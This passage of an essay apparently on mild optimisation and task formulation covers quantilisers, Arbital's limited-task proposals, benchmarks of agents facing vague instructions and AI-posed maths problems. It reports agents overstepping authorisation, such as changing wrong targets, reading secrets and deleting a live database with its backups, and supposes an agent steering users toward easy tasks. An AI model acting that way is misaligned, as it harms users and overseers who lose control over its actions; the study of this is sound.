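expected harm of the quantiliser = Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a) over the top fraction ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a) over all actions.

The inequality holds because drawing from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each action by at most 1/q. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

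In *When to use quantilization*, Carey (2019) explains why no other strategy does better than a quantiliser if the hidden effects of actions can only be harmful. A strategy that multiplied some action's probability by more than 1/q would have a weaker guarantee, since all the harm might lie in that action. Among strategies within this limit, a quantiliser achieves the highest expected usefulness because it raises the probability of the best actions as much as the limit allows.

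The guaranteed result is the average usefulness of the top fraction minus the largest possible expected harm, so a smaller q isn't always better. Suppose the average score is 5 for all actions, 8 for the best 10% and 8.5 for the best 1%, and actions drawn from the trusted distribution do an average of 0.05 points of hidden harm. Imitating the distribution then guarantees 5 − 0.05 = 4.95. A q of 0.1 guarantees 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, and a q of 0.01 guarantees only 8.5 − 5 = 3.5.

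Carey also describes cases where quantilising is the wrong choice. If hidden losses are small and limited, ordinary optimisation may do better. If hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee, because a quantiliser might discard the rare actions that do the most unmeasured good. Carey left open whether any important task suits a quantiliser. *Quantilization*, a page on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

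### Repeated decisions

The bound applies to a single draw, and Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers do badly when they make a series of decisions. Suppose a harm requires three particular steps in a row, and a human assistant would take each of them 1% of the time. The assistant would take all three once in a million attempts. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that draws each step separately might take each one 10 times as often, or 10% of the time. It would then take all three once in a thousand attempts, which is 1,000 times as often as the assistant.

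One response is to draw a complete plan instead of individual steps. This restores the factor of 10, but the agent can no longer pick an unusually good action at every step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisers to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves step by step between a finite number of states. Its algorithm finds the policy in polynomial time, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, it treats the hidden harm as a penalty for individual steps, so it covers harm that comes only from a combination of steps only when the states record what the agent has already done.

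### Finding a distribution to trust

The guarantee also offers little protection if the distribution is unsafe, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution could come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a language model on human writing and asking it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. Generating ten answers and taking the best would roughly correspond to a q of 0.1.

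The same essay gives reasons to doubt the benefits. The model might imitate someone who believes they are good but isn't. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers requires 1,000 times as much computation, and it makes the result both more capable and more dangerous because the chosen answer is less typical of what people do. A commenter replied that quantilisers should be compared with stronger forms of optimisation, not with the language model itself. That seems right, but the commenter also thought that an unsafe starting distribution was the bigger problem.

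An AI system that imitates trustworthy people can still be unsafe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study a related method in which developers train an agent to earn reward but penalise it for departing from a model's predictions of what people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor gives some probability to actions that people would never take, because it can't rule them out. The agent can then take those actions for a small penalty.

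Cohen and colleagues prove that, after an event with no precedent in the training data, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward with a limited penalty. This limit depends on how simply the event and the reward can be described, not directly on the amount of training data. More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues also found a milder form of this problem in a language model they fine-tuned.

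A quantiliser would have a similar weakness. If the predictor assigns a 1% chance to an action people would never take, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 may take it 10% of the time. Cohen and colleagues propose a predictor that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. Its exact form needs too much computation to run, so they couldn't test it.

### Tasks of limited scope

Yudkowsky's approach is to limit the task itself. *Task-directed AGI*, on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a system that carries out a series of human orders, each requiring limited effort and resources, instead of pursuing long-term goals on its own. Such a system can ask questions before and during the work, needs only enough power for the task, and doesn't require a complete description of human values.

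Yudkowsky gives the example of an order to paint all cars pink. The system shouldn't paint everything else in case some of it counts as a car, use poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or leave self-copying machines running afterwards. It should also stop when the job is done, which requires a goal where, past some point, more effort doesn't improve the result. If an agent is told to maximize the chance that the user has a hotel room, it has a reason to make ten bookings, because any single hotel might cancel.

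Telling the system to minimise its side effects doesn't fully solve this, because it might then optimise for having few side effects instead, for example by stopping people from noticing that their cars are pink. Yudkowsky wants a system that paints the cars with reasonably few side effects and then stops. He calls this "mild optimisation" and lists it as an open problem.

Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* divides the problem of communicating a task into three parts. For the hotel booking, the agent must be able to:

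- recognise an outcome in which the user has a suitable room;
- find a plan that leads there without bad side effects, such as cancelling a colleague's reservation to free a room;
- let the user confirm, by asking further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in comments on Arbital that consulting people about every important decision would soon become impractical. He proposed that the system predict what its users would say and consult them only occasionally. Such a system would fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if a system that always asked would have failed too. Christiano expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, since even a crude model of people would predict that they wouldn't order their own deaths.

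Yudkowsky replied that learning to avoid large effects and report the rest is probably much easier than predicting everything people would approve of. He also worried that a powerful search would find plans that people approve by mistake. He and Christiano disagree mainly about how bad the errors would be. Christiano's argument is strongest for obvious disasters, but an ordinary mistake about which database the user meant can also do serious damage if the system deletes the wrong one.

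### How much the system has to know about its user

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks systems by how well they understand their users. The hotel examples in the table show what each level would add.

| Level | What the system has to model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding of intentions | nothing about the user | The user has to check every plan for side effects. |
| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | what people generally care about | The agent avoids a hotel with a gas leak, though the request doesn't mention safety. |
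| Do What You Know I Understood | what the user believes | It points out that the "near" hotel is across a river with no bridge. |
| Do What I Know I Mean | the user's preferences, well enough to predict their choices | It infers that the user wants an easy journey and suggests a hotel on a direct bus line. |
| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | how new information would change the user's mind | It warns the user that the conference has moved. |
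| Extrapolated volition | what the user would want with much better knowledge and judgment | It decides whether the user should attend at all. |

The first three levels leave the user to judge whether the plan is good. From the fourth level on, the system relies on its own model of what the user wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that no one can fully test such a model by observing the user. At the fifth level, Arbital recommends that the system warn the user instead of acting on its conclusion, unless people have very good reason to trust the model.

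A better model can also make people less careful. If an agent is right 99% of the time, its user may stop checking its plans, even though one order in a hundred still goes wrong. Arbital suggests that a model of the user may be safer if it only flags problems in plans that another method produced.

Arbital describes a hypothetical system that reaches the fourth level by reading large amounts of online writing, which is roughly how language models learn about people. But an agent can know what people generally want without knowing which of two similar files a particular user wants to delete.

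### What agents do when they guess

In *AM-Bench*, unclear goals mostly stopped agents from finishing tasks, while unclear constraints mostly led them to break rules. The table separates ambiguous from missing information and shows how often agents asked a question. For comparison, Huang and colleagues found that agents with a complete specification finished 77.0% of tasks and obeyed the constraints in 98.7% of runs.

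| Defect | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

Agents asked most often when they had no goal, probably because they couldn't produce anything without one. They rarely asked about constraints, since they could finish the job without knowing them. Huang and colleagues estimated how results would change if every agent that asked a question went on to do as well as it had with the complete specification. The share of fully successful runs would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 33.7% to 36.8% when constraints were ambiguous.

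In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to summarise access logs. It produced the same report, byte for byte, in all 12 runs, but in some runs it also read secret material that it was supposed to leave alone.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents went beyond what the user had authorised. It used 69 tasks in DevOps, the work of managing software projects and the servers that run them, such as deleting old branches of a project. Each task had 32 wordings, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how clearly they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Five combinations of model and harness worked on every wording without having to request permission.

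Between 27.0% and 46.3% of all runs changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary, depending on the combination. Among runs in which the agent changed anything, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. The clarity of the target mattered most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs that acted did the right thing and nothing else. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", 8.6% did, and 75.1% changed a wrong object. Agents could not have known the right target in those cases and should not have acted, but they did about 60% of the time.

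Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They overstepped far more often on tasks that changed shared settings, such as how a service routes its traffic, than on tasks that changed a single object.

Some agents asked questions far more often than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs, and DeepSeek V4 in only 1.7%. The harness also made a difference. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own harness but in 10.5% with another. These were mostly small models, so the strongest current ones may be more careful. The study accepted only one action as correct for each task, so it may have counted a few reasonable alternatives as errors.

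Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep-research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They removed details that real researchers had often left out of their first questions, such as the time period, the exact technical term or the desired kind of answer. When they removed all of these details, the scores for meeting the original need fell by 26% to 65%, but the share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly. One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned surgery, the report was largely about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell by half.

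The table shows how the agents responded to the vaguest questions, as a range across three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed no gap. This doesn't show that stating assumptions makes a report worse, because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, agents may have noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill and missed those they could easily guess. The main reason to state an assumption is also to let users correct it, which the experiment didn't allow.

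### Limiting the damage of a wrong reading

An agent can begin with steps it can undo. The booking agent could reserve hotel A with free cancellation and then ask whether the $450 limit is nightly. If it is, and B still has a room, the agent switches to B. The expected score is 8.6, the same as for asking first, but the user doesn't risk ending up without a room while the agent waits.

Agents sometimes do this without special instructions. In one *AM-Bench* run that left out the goal, GLM-5.3 had to set permissions for a shared directory. It read the existing policy, asked which permissions the user wanted, and changed nothing in the meantime. Yudkowsky extends the idea to plans that an agent can abort at any time, along with any machines or programs the plans have started.

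This method depends on knowing which steps are reversible. Even reading can do harm, since an agent can't unread a secret. A backup makes a deletion reversible only if the backup survives. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent at the company PocketOS, reportedly working on a test system, deleted the live database and its backups.

Stating an assumption is faster than asking a question, because the work can continue without the user's answer. It works well for a chart or a short report, which the user can read and send back. It is less useful if the assumption is on page 20 or if the work took all night, and it can't prevent an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the wrong database.

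The user should approve the plan before the system takes an irreversible action. Approval only helps if the user can see what might be wrong. "Delete the old branch?" repeats the ambiguity of the request, while "Delete release-2.3, which two colleagues changed yesterday?" gives the user a reason to object. Reporting differences between what the user expects and what will happen is the third level of the Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy.

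Frequent requests for approval also become a formality. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic was concerned that users were tired of approving them. Ji and colleagues recommend requiring confirmation for irreversible or far-reaching actions and letting agents work freely on contained ones.

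Their agents took so little account of possible damage that it would be unwise to let an agent alone decide which actions need confirmation. Ji and colleagues suggest that the operating system intercept destructive commands and either block them or wait for a person to confirm them. This works even if the agent treats the request as clear, but someone still has to specify which commands to intercept.

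## Whether formulating a task is itself a kind of search

An agent formulates a task when it checks a request, repairs it or works out what its author meant. Simon argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* that this takes the same kind of ability as solving a task. In his view, AI systems can handle ill-structured problems with the methods they already use for well-structured ones, provided they can also recall the right information at the right time.

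### Simon's architect

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. At the start there is no definite test for a good design, and no list could cover every form and material the architect might consider. Simon models the architect as two mechanisms that take turns. The first is a problem solver that finds differences between the current state and the goal and picks moves that reduce them, like the General Problem Solver, an early program he helped to develop. The second is a noticing mechanism that recognises familiar features in the current problem, or in a drawing or model, and retrieves related constraints, subgoals and alternatives from memory. These change the problem the solver is working on.

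The design might proceed like this:

1. The client describes the family's needs and gives a budget, which Simon expects the architect to multiply by 1.5 or 2.
2. The idea of a house reminds the architect of other things to settle, such as the number of storeys and the type of frame.
3. The architect divides the structure into support, roofing, outer covering and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electricity.
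4. Thinking about the heating brings its requirements to mind. The house must stay at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and each square foot of wall loses k units of heat an hour for every degree of difference.

The architect now has a well-structured problem. If we ignore the roof and windows, the heating for a house with A square feet of wall must supply 75kA units an hour. But the design as a whole remains ill structured, because work on each part keeps bringing up new requirements.

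Retrieving everything relevant before starting would not help much. Simon points out that a solver able to use only a little information at a time would still have to find the right item when it needed it.

Simon concedes that an architect who works this way can easily forget earlier requirements while concentrating on one part. The finished house may then violate a requirement that the design met earlier, without the architect noticing. Other requirements may never come to mind. Architects reduce these risks by dividing the work into parts that have little effect on one another. Simon also quotes an account of British battleship design, in which about 14 departments contributed requirements and then met to settle the conflicts. A coding agent could similarly keep a list of requirements and test them all again at the end. That would catch forgotten requirements, but not one that nobody had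 thought of, such as the key-value store's missing storage requirement.

Some critics claimed that the real problem solving happens when someone structures the problem. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell replied that, if so, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem, since the later ones need no new structure. Their reply shows that solving a structured problem also takes work, but not that structuring it is the same kind of work. Simon had little direct evidence that it is. He cited a program that turned simple written instructions into input for a problem solver, and acknowledged that researchers had little experience with the large memories his model required. Language models now provide such a memory, and an agent that makes a plan, reads the results and revises the plan works much like Simon's architect. This gives his claim some support, although developers train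 these models with methods very different from those he discussed.

### Designers and puzzle solvers

The case against Simon comes partly from studies of designers by the cognitive scientists Vinod Goel and Peter Pirolli. *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* (Goel, 1992) compares three expert designers with two students, all of whom thought aloud as they worked. One designer, an architect, had to design an automated post office. The students had to solve the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5.

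The puzzle rewards deduction. In the last column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the next column, R is the last digit of L + L + 1, so R must be odd. Deductions accounted for 41% of the students' statements but only 1.3% of the designers'. Goel also found these differences:

- The designers decided for themselves when a design was good enough, while the puzzle itself determines when it is solved.
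- The designers could ignore many connections between parts. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts and considered 7.4% of the possible connections, while one student considered 20% of the connections between the puzzle's six columns.
- The designers tried to change the client's requirements to suit solutions they already knew. An architect who persuades a client to renovate a house instead of building a new one is still doing architecture, but someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess.

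The sample was very small, and the designers were experts while the puzzle solvers were undergraduates, so experience may explain some of the differences. Goel also concedes that design and puzzle solving are hard to tell apart at the level of individual states and moves. The results don't contradict Simon's claim, which was about the kinds of process involved, but they do show that people organise the two activities very differently. Later research on problem solving suggests that in both puzzles and design, people build a representation, recall patterns from earlier problems and search by rules of thumb, but use these processes differently when a problem has less structure.

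### Who does the formulating?

A more recent objection is that people formulate the problems and leave only simple computation to the machine. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, lists 17 human contributions to the success of generative AI, including the training data, the design of the network, the choice of problems and the prompt. The only machine contribution listed is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numerical parameters to reduce its errors.

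Roitblat gives Bongard problems as one example. The solver sees six drawings that share a feature and six that lack it, and has to say what the feature is. A developer trained a neural network on a million images made from 24 basic shapes, then got it to handle a simplified version in which it only had to choose between two images. Roitblat credits most of the intelligence to the developer, which seems fair in this case.

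As a general account, however, the list is based on a confusion between building a system and using it. By the same reasoning, a mathematician's teachers would deserve the credit for the mathematician's proofs. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works on a user's task, so the list also leaves out everything the model does then, such as choosing an intermediate step in a proof.

Roitblat also claims that current models cannot solve insight problems, which require a new way of looking at the problem, unless someone has already published the answer. A model can answer the mutilated chessboard problem, for example, by repeating the colouring argument from its training data.

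### What the open problems of 2026 show

AI systems have since solved many problems that had no published answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), five models attempted 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. They worked without human guidance or internet access, and Lean checked their proofs. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other models settled none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

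One of the five was a question Erdős first asked in 1931: how small can the largest of n positive whole numbers be if no two different selections from them have the same sum? The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by constructing a sequence of matrices and using them to derive sets of numbers whose maximum is as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as desired.

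Recasting a question about sums as one about matrices looks very much like the change of approach that Roitblat thought models couldn't make. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that it takes time to judge how new a proof's ideas are, since many solutions recombine known methods. But the model couldn't have copied its answer, because none existed yet. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove a more famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis. Since Alpöge took part, that proof is less direct evidence of what a model can do alone.

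These results are weaker evidence about who formulates the problems. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis and Erdős's conjectures long before any AI system attempted them. Bloom also selected the 68 conjectures, chose one question when the original was unclear, and reviewed the Lean statements that AI had written. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them.

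A long proof, however, requires a solver to formulate many smaller problems. In *Thinking Like a Mathematician*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses these intermediate goals. Some of its agents reason forward from the assumptions, some work backward from the conclusion, and others look for counterexamples. A coordinator uses their findings to revise the intermediate goals, while the final theorem stays fixed.

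One of the theorems answers a question Joseph Yukich asked in 1989. The question concerns n random points in a square, each holding an equal share of some sand, which is then spread evenly over the square at the lowest possible transport cost. This cost is on the scale of √(log n/n), and Yukich asked whether the ratio of the two approaches a fixed number as n grows. Mathematicians already knew the number for a square whose opposite edges are joined.

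The lowest cost equals the best score achievable by any "height map" in a certain set, which excludes maps that are too steep. The agents first tried to correct each map near the edges so that opposite edges would match. A counterexample showed that the correction could make a map too steep. Meanwhile, the agents working backward found that the proof needed only the average best score, not the individual maps. The coordinator therefore replaced the goal of correcting every map with that of comparing sets of maps.

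Each new map is half the difference between two old maps, so the shape they share cancels. Suppose the old maps' scores for one random pattern range from −3 to 7. The best new score is then (7 − (−3))/2 = 5. If every random value changes sign, the old scores range from −7 to 3, and the best new score is still 5. The best old scores, 7 and 3, also average 5. The new maps therefore keep the average that the proof requires, and they are easier to match at the edges. Lean verified the final result.

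This is strong evidence that AI systems can formulate problems that serve a fixed goal. The process also resembles Simon's model, since counterexamples supply much of the information that changes the problem. It is less clear whether the agents need separate roles. The same underlying system failed on two other open problems without separate roles, but it ran under different conditions.

### Systems that choose their own tasks

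Some systems don't start from a fixed goal. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed searching for a new task and a change to the solver at the same time. The system accepts a pair only if it can show that:

1. the old solver cannot do the new task;
2. the changed solver can do it;
3. the changed solver can still do every earlier task.

Every task includes a test that a program can run. The search favours pairs of tasks and solvers that are simple to describe and quick to check, and it adopts the first pair that passes. Copying a pattern might therefore be an acceptable task at the beginning. Once the solver can copy any pattern, copying tasks no longer count as new, and the system has to look for something else. Doing an earlier task with less time or memory also counts as a new task.

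Inventing a task can be easier than solving a given one, because the system is free to choose something just beyond its present abilities. But the three conditions ensure only that a task is new and solvable, not that it is worth doing. Schmidhuber admits that this greedy approach may collect easy tasks and delay harder ones with greater long-term benefits. The skills the system learns may not help with tasks that people set, and learning them may even slow it down. He suggests steering the system by inserting tasks from people, and warns against running a general version in an uncontrolled setting, because its curiosity could conflict with human intentions.

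More recent systems look for worthwhile tasks in the mathematical literature. *Cette IA fouille des milliers d'articles* (Adrien, 2026) describes FAR, a system that researchers can give a field instead of a particular problem. In a trial on combinatorics, FAR started with 51,110 papers, found 4,717 problems that people had posed and that still appeared to be open, and produced 1,050 answers that it presented as new. AI checkers accepted 598 of these, and FAR's final filter selected 77 as interesting enough for mathematicians to examine. Its developers checked 15 of the most interesting results and found all of them correct, though someone had already published one.

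In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) had each agent propose new conjectures starting from a published paper. Half of the agents had to map how related theorems built on one another, for example by weakening an assumption or covering more cases, and then propose a next step. The others could work as they liked. One paper, on a game called Wythoff Nim, showed that a certain result still holds if someone relabels finitely many positions. An agent that had mapped the theorems proposed extending this to a family of similar games.

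Three language models judged the conjectures from 30 papers. They preferred the map-based conjectures in 50 comparisons and the others in 29, with 11 ties. They rated the map-based conjectures as more significant but less plausible. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers preferred the map-based conjectures for eight of those papers and agreed with the models' majority on nine. The evidence is tentative, since the models' preference is not statistically significant if each paper counts once.

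AI systems can therefore pose research problems as well as solve them. Judging whether the problems are good is harder, and Kambhamettu and colleagues say there is no clear criterion.

### The regress of criteria

A search for formulations needs a criterion for judging them. That criterion may be wrong too, and any search for a better one must rely on yet another criterion. Suppose a booking agent chooses between readings of the $450 limit by the rule "prefer a reading that some hotel satisfies". It will choose the nightly limit, which may not be what the user meant. The agent could search for a better rule, perhaps by testing how often each rule identified what past users wanted. But it would then need a method for determining what those users wanted, and that method could also be wrong.

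Roitblat similarly asks where the choice of quantity comes from when intelligence is defined as maximising some quantity. The regress of criteria means that search can't supply everything a formulation needs. It doesn't show that machines lack an ability that people have, because people's criteria depend on other criteria too. It also doesn't refute Simon, whose architect gets requirements from the client, from memory and from the world.

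The regress matters little when there is a fixed goal. In the proof about Yukich's question, an intermediate goal was useful if it helped prove the theorem, and Lean could check the result. A hotel request or a new conjecture has no fixed goal, so the search has to rely on something else.

The search could stop when a person approves the formulation. This works well when the person has the right to decide, as the user does about the hotel budget. However, people often approve things without noticing a defect. Goel's designers also tried to change what their clients expected, so a client's approval may partly reflect what suited the designer. An AI agent could similarly steer a user by presenting the task it finds easiest as the natural choice.

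Evidence about preferences can help when nobody is available to approve a formulation, or when there are too many to review. But as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption that behaviour alone can't test, so the regress continues. When language models judge conjectures, someone has to assume that the models' preferences match mathematicians' preferences. If they don't, a system could produce what *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes as a separate strand of "AI mathematics" that people may find uninteresting.

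The results of an action can reveal mistakes that neither the user nor the agent foresaw. Simon describes a robot that compares the results of its actions with its predictions and revises its picture of the world when they differ. This corrects false beliefs about what will happen, but it doesn't determine which results are good. Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked and that this didn't greatly disturb Wright. Rain can reveal a leak, but whether the house is a failure depends on what its owner wanted. Results can also arrive too late to help, as when an agent learns that it chose the wrong database only after deleting it.

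These sources of correction work best together. A map can show that a hotel is across a river with no bridge, and earlier bookings can suggest that the user dislikes long walks. If the only suitable hotel costs $570, the user still has to decide whether it is worth the money.
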